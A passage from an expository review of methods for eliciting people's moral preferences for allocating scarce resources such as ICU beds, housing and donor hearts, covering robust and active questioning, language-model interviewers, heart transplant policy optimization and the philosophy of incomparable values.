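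In exchange, each answer rules out fewer weights. A correct first answer would leave weights from 0 to 0.59 instead of 0 to 0.5. Researchers must also choose σ in advance, and if they set it too low, the original problem returns.

To pick the next question, the method solves

$$\max_{q}\; \min_{s}\; \max_{x}\; \min_{w \in W(q,s)}\; w^\top x,$$

where *W(q, s)* is the set of weights that remain after answer *s* to question *q*. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each policy has a floor, its utility under the least favorable remaining weights. The best recommendation is the policy with the highest floor. The method assumes that the person will give whichever answer leaves that floor lowest, and picks the question for which the result is still as high as possible.

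Vayanos and colleagues also give a version that minimizes maximum regret, which can lead to a different choice than maximizing worst-case utility. Once the agency knows that *w* is above 0.5, the worst-case utility is 0.5 for the years-first policy and 0.6 for the balanced policy, so maximizing it selects the balanced policy. Minimizing maximum regret selected the years-first policy at the same point. The researchers found that the best questions differ too, so someone has to decide before the interview starts which kind of caution is appropriate.

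### A trial with COVID-19 policies

The early evidence for this method came from simulations, where researchers know the true weights because they chose them. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested it on people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Participants imagined being healthcare professionals in May 2020 and compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients would get a critical care bed.

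The researchers generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days waited, then simulated each one with British data from April to July 2020. For each policy, participants saw the life years saved, overall survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The 25 policies make 300 pairs. Each participant judged ten pairs chosen by the robust method and ten random pairs, in one order or the other, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear their minds. To avoid delays, the researchers worked out the next question in advance for each of 29,523 possible sequences of answers.

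The program then recommended one policy based on the robust questions and another based on the random ones, and participants chose between the two. After the researchers removed careless and repeat entries, 193 people remained. Of these, 38 had no preference, in some cases because the two recommendations were the same policy. Among the other 155, 94 preferred the policy from the robust questions and 61 preferred the policy from the random ones. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% improvement, which is the lead of 33 people divided by 155.

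A lead of that size is unlikely to be luck, and the comparison was fair because the same rule turned both sets of answers into a recommendation. But the baseline was random questions, and 39% of those with a preference still chose the policy recommended from them. Johnston and colleagues don't claim that either policy was anyone's favorite among the 25.

The participants may not have thought very hard, either. They took 6.5 minutes on average to complete 21 comparisons and three puzzles, so they spent less than 20 seconds on each pair of policies, and each policy was described by 14 figures. No two of 128 participants gave the same sequence of answers to the robust questions. The researchers conclude that no single policy would suit everyone, although hasty answers would also produce variety. About half the participants reported working in healthcare, but the participants were mostly young,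 white and male, and nobody's treatment depended on their choices.

### When adaptive questions do harm

Active learning chooses each question based on earlier answers, so its success depends on how well those answers predict later ones. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, doubt that moral judgments are stable enough for this. People facing an unfamiliar dilemma may form their views as they answer, so their first answers may not reflect the view they end up with.

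The researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons and measured how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the comparison closest to a tie under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
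|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no errors | More accurate |
| Changes weights once, 5 attributes | Bayesian method often recovers and overtakes |
| Changes weights after 20 or 30 questions, 10 attributes | Often similar or worse |
| Uses if-then rules instead of weights | About the same |
| Makes random errors in comparing utilities | Bayesian method more accurate |
| Has weights that vary from question to question | Little or no advantage |

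The harm comes from choosing questions based on answers that no longer apply. Suppose someone starts by weighing ten facts about each patient and after 20 questions decides to consider only life years. By then, an active method is focusing on distinctions that mattered under the old weights, and its next questions continue from there. Random questions cover the whole range, so they reveal the change sooner.

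Well-chosen questions help to find a person's weights when those weights are fixed and the person sometimes misjudges a close call. They help little when the weights themselves shift with every question, because the most that any method can then recover is an average.

Designers can discard the first few answers, give recent ones more influence, or let the model include interactions between attributes. Keswani and colleagues point out that most of these remedies require knowing in advance what kind of problem to expect. Their results come entirely from simulated people, so they show how active learning could fail but not how often it does. However, Boerstler and colleagues' kidney survey found that many people's weights changed from one session to the next, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. Since the Bayesian method performed better than the one that looks for near ties, a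 cautious designer could use it and mix in some random questions as a check.

### Language models as interviewers

With all these methods, people can only answer set questions about a fixed list of attributes. Someone who thinks the list leaves out something important cannot tell the program. Large language models could remove that restriction, because they can interview people in ordinary language and ask follow-up questions.

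One line of work trains language models to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with complete profiles of people's taste in films. A language model wrote a question for each detail in a profile, and the researchers deleted the details one at a time, from the most specific to the most general. They then trained a second model to reverse the process by taking a partial profile and producing the question that would restore the next detail. It learned to ask broad questions, such as which genres someone likes, before asking about particular directors.

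That order makes sense for films but is riskier for allocation, because a broad question about whether urgency matters more than distance can be ambiguous, as the lung exercise showed. The study also used a simulated user, whose broad and specific answers could be expected to agree because they came from the same profile.

A language model that only chats also keeps no explicit record of what it has learned about the person or how certain that information is, so its conclusions can shift from one turn to the next and are hard to inspect. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to conduct the conversation but keeps the person's preferences in a separate statistical model.

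GUIDE represents its uncertainty with 200 guesses at the person's weights, called particles, each with a probability. Utility is linear. After an answer *y* to question *q*, the system updates the log probability $\ell_i$ of each particle $w_i$:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \log p(y \mid w_i, q).$$

If two particles start out equally probable, and the answer was 80% likely under the first and 20% likely under the second, the first becomes four times as probable as the second.

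Each particle also implies a ranking of the available options, and GUIDE gives priority to the question with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of those rankings. Two sets of weights that produce the same ranking count as agreeing. In the example with two policies, that question would be whether *w* is above 0.6, which also had the highest value of information.

A person may compare two options, say which of two considerations matters more, or answer a question about rules. When a person writes freely, the language model gives each consideration a positive or negative score according to what the text implies about it. GUIDE then raises the probability of particles that fit those scores. It limits how far a single statement can move the probabilities, so a misreading by the model does less damage.

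If someone raises a concern that the existing considerations don't cover, the language model can propose a new consideration. GUIDE accepts it only if it corresponds to measured features of the options and adds something the current list lacks. For example, GUIDE could not add patients' dignity unless the data included some measure of it.

GUIDE records rules separately from weights. A hard rule disqualifies any option that breaks it. A soft rule penalizes an option according to how badly it breaks the rule and how confident the person is in the rule. Keeping rules separate could be useful in allocation, where some people would reject a policy that breaks a certain rule, whatever its benefits.

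Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on choosing an investment portfolio from a list of 75. Another language model simulated five kinds of investor, including an aggressive young saver and a cautious retiree, each with hidden weights. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 15 turns for each investor. After one turn, GUIDE's recommendations had an average regret of 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. By turn five, GUIDE's regret had fallen to 0.038, more than 90% below both earlier systems.

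Much of GUIDE's early lead came from its prior, which was based on a national survey of investors, and from its search for relevant considerations during the first exchanges. A version that had both but could ask only for comparisons between options started at almost the same regret, 0.279. The variety of question types helped in the next few turns but could do harm later. For the young saver and the retiree, the full system's regret rose again after its low point, and the version limited to comparisons ended with lower regret. The researchers suggest that late questions disturbed estimates that were already good. GUIDE normally stops when its rankings settle, but the test ran all 15 turns.

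All the participants were simulated investors choosing for themselves, so the results are not evidence about people making ethical allocations. The simulation also favored GUIDE, because the investors' hidden utilities were linear, as GUIDE assumes. Keswani and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the advantage could disappear with people who reason by rules or change their minds.

GUIDE bases its prior for each new user on a segment of the population, matched by traits such as age and the assets they own. This is a sensible way to guess someone's attitude to financial risk, but in kidney allocation it would mean assuming what a person thinks is fair from the group they belong to. Developers can inspect and edit every rule behind the prior, so they could at least find and remove such an assumption.

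### When to ask and when to act

Guesses based on the population serve typical people best. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tendencies. A language model asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest, getting *B* wrong. The user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, so each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does.

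Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and each preference has a 10% chance of departing from the group's tendency. The model's formula then gives these average utilities:

| Questions asked | Majority user | Minority user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Asking no questions is better on average, because the language model can treat every user as part of the majority and usually be right. But the result for minority users is very poor. Asking two questions raises their utility from 1 to 6, though it bothers everyone else. Park and colleagues conclude that a designer who cares about inequality between users should ask more questions.

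The case for asking more questions is stronger in allocation, where an official's answers might shape a policy for thousands of patients. Two more questions take a minute of the official's time, and it would be absurd to treat them as equal to two wrong guesses about the policy. The real limit is still fatigue, since tired people give worse answers.

Some questions are unnecessary at any price. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that a language model should act whenever at least one action is acceptable under every preference the person might still have. In symbols, if Γ(*p*) is the set of acceptable actions under preferences *p*, the model should act when

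$$\bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing.$$

(Γ here is unrelated to the error budget.) If acceptable means best, this means finding an option with a maximum regret of zero. If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask the question that distinguishes between those preferences. If the requirements rule out every action, no information about preferences will help, so the model should propose the change to the requirements that gives up the least.

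Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 problems in allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in cases where it should simply have acted, as did 468 of the 551 errors made by Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet. Both models were more reliable on apartments and meetings than on object allocation and matching.

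On a separate set of paired problems, where one problem in each pair required action and the other did not, GPT-6 Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs. That rose to 98.33% when the researchers specified exactly what the response had to contain, so unclear instructions caused part of the tendency to intervene needlessly.

In these problems, the set of preferences that remain possible is known exactly. In an interview, the software has to infer that set from the person's answers. If an early mistake removes the person's real preferences from the set, the software will still follow the rule and stop asking once one action is acceptable under all the remaining preferences, even though that action may be wrong.

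## Preferences over the results of a whole policy

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should judge what an allocation system achieves, such as how long patients live and how many disadvantaged patients get transplants, rather than the rules that decide who gets each organ. On this view, people can say what they want from the system, but a computer is better at finding the rule that achieves it.

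*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides et al., 2026) gives an example in which giving a donor heart to the patient who would gain more life years from it lowers the total gained. A heart of blood type O arrives that would add 10 years to the life of a patient with type AB or 9 years to the life of a patient with type O. The next heart is type A, which only the AB patient can use. If the AB patient has already received the first heart, the second goes to waste and the total gain is 10 years. If the type O patient received the first heart, the AB patient can gain 10 years from the second, for a total of 19.

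Someone who picked the first patient had reasonable values but couldn't foresee the next donor, and a question about two patients gave them no way to allow for one.

It isn't always clear what counts as a means. In a tentative survey about heart allocation, respondents gave 13.9% of the weight to whether a patient had been a living donor. Anagnostides and colleagues think this weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients, though they accept that rewarding past donors may encourage more people to donate. In that case the reward is a means of getting more organs, but someone who thinks donors have earned their priority would see it as an end in itself.

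### Housing policies in Los Angeles

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles in January 2024. The housing system had 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied. For years, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) prioritized people using a survey that scored their vulnerability from 0 to 17. Scores of 12 or more led to a recommendation for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with health care and other services. Scores of 7 or less led to a recommendation for rapid rehousing, which is short-term help with rent. People with scores in between could get either.

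Nobody had designed this rule to achieve particular results. Black and White people received housing at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness about twice as often. Vayanos and colleagues therefore wanted officials to compare policies by their results. The USC Center for AI in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* describes the aim as learning how much efficiency people would give up for fairness or transparency.

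The researchers generated 25 candidate policies. Each was a decision tree that put a person through at most three yes-or-no tests, then set their chances of getting supportive housing, rapid rehousing or services only. To make the policies differ, the researchers drew random weights for each one and computed the best tree for those weights, given the housing available.

Seventeen attributes described each policy. One was the share of people still housed after a year. Ten gave that share for separate groups by race, gender and age, and three gave it for the worst-off race, gender and age groups. The last three counted the tests in the tree, the facts about people it used, and the tests that involved race, gender or age.

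No one had ever used these policies, so the researchers estimated their results from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 regional homelessness networks. For each person, they calculated

$$m_\pi + (y - m_T)\,\frac{\pi_T}{\mu_T},$$

and then averaged over everyone. Here $m_\pi$ is the predicted chance that the person would still be housed under the new policy, and $m_T$ is the predicted chance with the help they actually received. The outcome *y* is 1 if they were still housed and 0 if not. The new policy would have given them that same help with probability $\pi_T$, and the old system gave it with probability $\mu_T$.

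The second term corrects errors in the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of a group would stay housed with rapid rehousing, but the true figure is 70%. The old system gave rapid rehousing to half of the group, and the new policy would give it to everyone. Recipients who stayed housed count as 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and those who didn't count as 0.6 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.6, for an average of 0.8. The other half, who got something else, count as 0.6 each. The overall average is therefore 0.7, the true figure.

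The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the help people got and how they fared. If case workers gave rapid rehousing to people they judged likely to cope, and didn't record that judgment, the policy will look better than it is.

Vayanos and colleagues then tested their robust questions on 50 simulated officials. After seven questions, the program consistently recommended the best of the 25 policies if the answers were free of errors, and one of the top six if they contained errors. The researchers left the questioning of LAHSA's real policymakers for later.

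Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who directly influence LAHSA's rules, two of whom had been homeless themselves. They showed them two versions of an AI policy that assigns people to queues for different kinds of help. The first version, allocation parity, gave supportive housing to every racial group at the same rate. The second, outcome parity, made every group equally likely to leave homelessness. A policy can rarely achieve both. In simulations, each version helped about 300 more people leave homelessness than the historical policy.

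The policymakers disagreed about which version was fairer. One preferred allocation parity because predictions of who will leave homelessness depend on who got help in the past. Another pointed out that not everyone needs supportive housing. Someone still has to choose which results to ask about, and the 17 attributes cover each group's outcomes but not its share of supportive housing, so an official who favored allocation parity could not have expressed that view through them.

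Many of the policymakers also distrusted the data, which they called "horrible" and "messy". One explained that staff record a person as housed but often don't check whether the placement worked. This is a serious problem for asking officials to choose between predicted results, because the predictions come from those records. Even so, 12 of the 13 ended the interview with a positive or mixed view of AI matching, and most wanted people to stay involved in the decisions.

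### Six results of heart allocation

Zilberstein and colleagues asked real people about whole policies in their 2026 study of heart transplants. After discussions with clinicians, they described each policy by six results. The next table gives the range they used for each result and two policies from one of their questions.

| Result | Range | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
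| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Transplant within one year of listing | 40% to 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate, socioeconomically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 854 | 805 |

Life years gained are the extra years a recipient can expect to live compared with staying on the waiting list. Socioeconomically disadvantaged patients come from communities that score at least 80 on an index of economic distress. Biologically disadvantaged patients have type O blood or antibodies against the tissue of more than half of donors, which means that few hearts are compatible with them.

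The screen also showed the differences as yearly totals, such as 692 fewer deaths under policy B. Participants chose A, B or "too close to call", and could explain their choice in writing.

The policies in the questions were hypothetical, and some may be impossible to achieve. The researchers wanted a utility function that would still be useful after medical practice or the supply of donors changed, whereas the Los Angeles method chooses among a fixed set of policies.

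### Why the utility function has to be simple

The researchers proved that elicitation can take exponentially many questions if they assume only that better results never make a policy worse. They therefore assumed that utility is linear.

The proof uses policies that do equally well on half of the results and get the lowest score on the rest. There are 20 such policies with six results and 184,756 with 20 results. None is at least as good as another on every result, so a person could approve of any selection of them and reject the others without contradiction. We therefore can't infer from someone's approval of one of these policies whether they would approve of any other.

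Suppose two people each have a list of policies they approve of, and we want a policy that is on both lists. By an established theorem, finding out whether the lists overlap can take an amount of information proportional to the number of possible policies, which grows exponentially with the number of results. A comparison with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons needed can also grow exponentially.

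The proof concerns how the number of questions grows with the number of results. It rules out a method that works for every possible set of values and stays practical as the list of results gets longer. With a linear function, the minimum number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of results times the logarithm of the precision required. The proof doesn't show that six results, with only 20 policies, are too many for a more flexible function, such as one in which each extra life year counts for a little less.

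### Cutting planes and sieving

The algorithm has two phases. It begins with every possible set of six weights that add up to 1. If there were only three results to weight, these sets would form a triangle, and each answer would rule out the part on one side of a straight line. With six weights, each answer rules out the sets on one side of a flat surface called a cutting plane.

As in the halving procedure, each cut goes near the middle of what remains. The algorithm uses a point called the analytic center,

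$$\bar{w} = \arg\max_w \left[\sum_i \log w_i + \sum_a \log(a^\top w + \delta)\right],$$

where each *a* is the difference between a policy the person chose and the one they rejected, and δ is a small allowance for error. Ties add similar terms. Since the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the formula keeps $\bar{w}$ away from every boundary. The program then constructs two policies that would be equally good under the weights $\bar{w}$, and that differ in the direction where the true weights are most uncertain.

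Cutting works quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise, and no one can predict how many questions it will need. The algorithm therefore switches to sieving after 30 questions. Sieving scores each result from 0 at the bad end of its range to 1 at the good end, and uses only policies whose squared scores add up to 1. A person's favorite among these has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, someone whose weights are in the ratio 3 to 4 will like scores of 0.6 and 0.8 best.

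The program starts with a grid of millions of such policies, removes those that the earlier answers have already ruled out, and then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a small random sample and asks enough comparisons to sort it from best to worst.
2. It keeps the best policy in the sample.
3. It removes every policy in the grid that cannot be better than that one, given the order of the sample.

The third step requires no more questions. Suppose someone prefers scores of (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). They must give the first result more weight, so they will also prefer (0.8, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.87), and the program can remove that policy without asking. In the basic version of sieving, each round removes at least half of the remaining policies on average. Once only a few are left, the person picks the best. For *d* results and a permitted error of ε in the weights, the expected number of questions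 is at most of the order of

$$d^2 \log^2(1/\epsilon)\,\log\!\big(d \log(1/\epsilon)\big),$$

plus the first 30.

This guarantee assumes that the answers contain no errors. Sieving combines several answers to reach each conclusion, so small mistakes can add up. In simulations with six results, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than cutting alone, sieving alone, or a method based on minimax regret. Another method, which estimates the weights by binary search, was about as fast, but with noisy answers the combined algorithm's weights were 30% more accurate.

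### What 26 people wanted

The researchers sent the survey to academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average. Losing almost half of the people who started is a serious drawback, even if the weights are precise, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, and 16 were 35 or younger.

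Everyone who finished then answered ten random test questions. Each person's own utility function predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding questions people found too close to call. Guessing would get about half of the remaining questions right. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers also disregarded errors where the two policies' utilities differed by no more than 0.1. That is a generous allowance, because the policies they later compared differed by less than 0.16.

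| Result | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Socioeconomically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight applies to the full range of its result. On average, then, participants valued one more life year per heart as much as a 3.9-percentage-point increase in survival on the waiting list, or 544 fewer miles of travel. But participants disagreed a good deal, especially about biologically disadvantaged patients.

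A linear function can't represent the preferences of someone who insists on a minimum survival rate or thinks that small differences don't matter. To see whether the linear function was missing preferences like these, Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the explanations that 13 participants had written, along with those participants' earlier choices, and asked the models to predict the participants' test answers.

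The linear functions correctly predicted 82.3% of these answers, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73.1%. When the language model was also given the linear function's prediction, its accuracy rose to 79.2%. This was still lower than the linear functions' accuracy, so the language model must have replaced correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Using the language model only for close calls didn't help either.

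These results weakly support linear utility. There were only 130 test answers, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. The other two models were small, and the researchers did not try a stronger one such as GPT-6 Astra. They also did not fit a different formula, such as an additive function with curves, which would have tested more directly whether utility is linear.

### How good is the optimized policy?

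The researchers averaged the participants' weights and searched for a policy with the highest utility under those averages. They first computed the best allocation of hearts from January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which donors and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without information about future arrivals. The network adds a correction to each patient's predicted life years, and the patient with the highest total gets the heart.

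They tested the policy on data from April to December 2019. The current US rules sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, then by waiting time. The greedy policy always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years. The last column shows the best possible result for a planner who knew the future.

| Result | Current rules | Greedy | Optimized | Hindsight optimum |
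|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within one year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Socioeconomically disadvantaged patients | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
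| **Utility** | **0.308** | **0.430** | **0.441** | **0.466** |
| **Share of hindsight optimum** | **0.66** | **0.92** | **0.95** | **1.00** |

The optimized policy beats the current rules on everything except distance. If the simulation is right, anyone who doesn't care a lot about distance should prefer it, so this result hardly depends on who took the survey.

The weights matter more in the choice between the optimized and greedy policies. The optimized policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart than the greedy policy, but more disadvantaged patients get transplants. Its utility is only 0.011 higher, so a group that cared less about disadvantaged patients might well have preferred the greedy policy. Most of the improvement over the current rules came from using predicted life years at all, which doesn't require asking anyone about their values.

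The ratios are hard to interpret because they depend on where each scale starts, which is arbitrary. Suppose the survival scale started at 80% instead of 50%, and each percentage point still counted for the same amount. All four utilities would fall by 0.168. The ratio for the current rules would drop from 0.66 to 0.47, and the ratio for the optimized policy from 0.95 to 0.92. The share of the possible improvement over the current rules that each policy achieves is more meaningful, because it doesn't depend on the starting points. The greedy policy achieves 77% of that improvement and the optimized policy 84%.

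The ranges in the questions also poorly matched the policies' simulated results. Participants compared survival rates from 50% to 100% and gave survival more than a quarter of the weight. In the simulation, the policies' survival rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, so survival made almost no difference. The range for life years started at 5, above the 4.53 under the current rules. Applying the weights to these policies assumes that people make the same trade-offs across the whole range and beyond it.

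A high score is also unsurprising when the policy was optimized for the same utility function used to score it. The score shows that the optimization worked, but not that the function represents what people want. In the COVID-19 trial, participants saw the recommended policies and chose between them. Zilberstein and colleagues could have run the same check by showing participants the first three columns of results.

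The biggest uncertainty is the increase from 4.53 to 10.10 life years, which accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in utility. Both figures are predictions from statistical models, because no one can observe how long a patient would have lived after a transplant they didn't have. Some predictions will be too high by chance, and a policy based on the largest predicted gains will tend to select those patients. The current rules don't use the predictions, so this kind of error doesn't inflate their results.

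A replay of 2019 also can't show how hospitals would react to a new policy. In 2018, the heart rules gave high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart move blood. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the share of patients who had one before their transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Hospitals could learn to influence a life-years score in the same way. They also accept fewer than 1% of the hearts they are offered, but in the model that Zilberstein and colleagues used to develop the optimization method, a heart always goes to the patient the policy picks.

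### How individuals are treated

People may care about how a policy treats each patient as well as about its totals. In the example of the two hearts, suppose the type A heart arrives only with probability *q*. Giving the type O heart to the second patient then yields 9 + 10*q* expected life years, compared with 10 for giving it to the first. A policy that maximizes expected life years will therefore give the type O heart to the second patient whenever *q* is above 0.1. At *q* = 0.2 the expected total is 11 years, but the first patient, who has the most to gain, has an 80% chance of getting no heart.

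Someone who compares only totals will choose that policy, and may be horrified to learn what it does. Perhaps they haven't thought about the second patient, who will die if the first gets the type O heart. But they may also have thought it through and believe that a doctor shouldn't withhold a heart from the patient it would help most because of a one-in-five chance of another.

Defenders of judging ends can reply that such views belong in the optimization as constraints:

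$$\max_{\pi \in F} \; w^\top x(\pi),$$

where *x*(π) is the list of results of policy π, and *F* contains only the policies that treat individuals acceptably. The heart simulation already has constraints of this form, since a donor and recipient must have compatible blood types and be within 1,000 nautical miles of each other. Another constraint could forbid passing over the patient with the most to gain unless the chance of another suitable heart is at least 50%. When *q* is 0.2, this costs one expected life year. Being able to calculate that cost is a real advantage, because people can decide whether the protection is worth it.

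But someone has to choose the 50%, and asking people about it means asking them to judge a rule. The reply is therefore inconsistent with part of the original argument. People can leave most of the design to a computer, but they still need to say which ways of reaching a good total they reject.

Constraints are also absolute, while many people have concerns that other considerations can outweigh. Someone may think that a long wait gives a patient a claim to a heart, but not if another patient would live 15 years longer with it. Such a concern works better as another item on the list, with its own weight. Vayanos and colleagues included the number of tests in a decision tree this way, since a simple rule is easier to explain to the people it affects. Their list therefore included some means as well as ends.

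Other concerns are too specific to individual cases for either approach. One Los Angeles policymaker explained that the records may list a disability without saying which. A client with a prosthetic leg might need very different housing from one with schizophrenia. Case workers know these details and can make exceptions. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who seem to game the heart allocation rules may similarly be correcting a crude measure of how sick their patient is. Exceptions like these protect individuals, but they also change the policy's overall results. When Johnston and colleagues simulated the gains they showed to policymakers, they assumed that staff would follow every recommendation.

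## Whether moral judgments have the form of a utility function

The linear functions in the heart transplant study predicted about three quarters of people's answers. Some of the other answers were probably mistakes, but some may have come from people whose moral judgments don't fit a linear function, or any utility function. Elicitation software would still produce weights for these people, because it fits weights to whatever answers people give.

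### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose a member of a transplant committee compares patient A, who would gain 15 years from a kidney and has waited 2, with patient B, who would gain 10 and has waited 6. After careful thought, the member decides that neither has the better claim. If the claims were exactly equal, any small added advantage would decide between them, so A should get the kidney if A would instead gain 15 years and one month. But the member may find the choice just as hard.

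Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B were not equally good. No utility function can represent these judgments, because two numbers are equal if neither is higher, and raising either one would then make it higher than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later cowrote *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

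One explanation, which Joseph Raz defended, is that the two options are incomparable, meaning there is no truth about how they compare. Another is that one patient has the better claim, or the claims are equal, but the member can't tell which. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies to this second explanation with a choice between coffee and tea. People who have tasted both know everything relevant to which tastes better to them, yet they may judge that neither tastes better, even after someone makes the tea slightly more fragrant. This reply is weaker for kidneys, because nobody has the authority about whose claim is stronger that people have about their own tastes.

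A third explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that we can't use the argument to tell incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

Chang thinks that some hard cases involve a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Applied to kidneys, her argument would start by reducing A's gain from 15 years, a month at a time, until A would gain only one month. At that point A clearly has a weaker claim than B, so the two are comparable. She holds that a small change in one respect can't make comparable options incomparable, so A and B must also be comparable when A would gain two months, and so on back up to 15 years. Since neither is better at 15 years and they aren't equal, they must be on a par. Critics have attacked this reasoning, which resembles the puzzle in which losing one hair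 never makes anyone bald. Chang denies that it depends on vagueness.

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, tested how common the small-improvement pattern is. They asked 151 people online to name a pair of drinks, events or courses of study where they couldn't say which was better. The researchers then offered a 5% discount on one of the two.

| Choice | Discount did not settle it | Of these, preferred the discounted option to the same option at full price |
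|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 | 6 |
| Events | 14 | 3 |
| Courses of study | 29 | 17 |

Only the people in the last column, about one in six participants, showed the whole pattern. The true share is probably higher. When the researchers asked new participants only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price, 85% to 91% said yes, so people in the main experiment may have adjusted their last answer to fit the earlier ones. The pattern was most common for courses of study, the most important of the three choices. Choosing who gets a kidney is even more important, but these participants were choosing for themselves.

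Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, looked for a way to tell incomparability from parity. They reasoned that if two careers can't be compared at all, only the appeal of extra holidays offered with one of them can decide the choice, so people who care most about holidays should need the fewest extra days to choose that career. They concluded that parity, or a rough kind of equality, fitted their results better than strict incomparability.

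A common reply is to describe the person with a set of utility functions instead of one. An option is better only if every function in the set scores it higher. Suppose the committee member gives each life year a weight of 0.10 and each year of waiting a weight anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15. A's lead over B then ranges from 0.10 to −0.10, so neither is better. Six more months of life for A would add 0.05 to the lead, which would still leave A behind under some weights, but 18 more months would put A ahead under all of them.

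Methods based on minimax regret already use sets of utility functions, but those sets represent what the researcher doesn't yet know, and they shrink as the researcher asks more questions. The committee member has no exact weight to discover. If a program forced the member to choose every time, the halving procedure would still end with an interval 0.03 wide, but most of that precision would come from the procedure.

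Sets of functions also have strange consequences when chance is involved. Suppose someone cares about transplant rates in two disadvantaged groups and gives each group a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the weights summing to 1. One policy raises both rates by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10. A second raises only the first group's rate, by 22 points, and a third raises only the second group's rate, also by 22 points. The second and third policies are each worth between 8.8 and 13.2, depending on the weights, so neither is better or worse than the first. But a coin toss between them is worth 11 whatever the weights are. The person should therefore prefer the coin toss to the first policy, even though they don't prefer either of its possible results to that policy.

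*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that the problem is general. It proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Transitivity may fail too, since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty that violate both completeness and transitivity. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences but not intransitive ones.

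### Asking for a coin flip

Most surveys give people no way to say that they can't decide. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of this by giving two groups 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other 62 people could also say "flip a coin".

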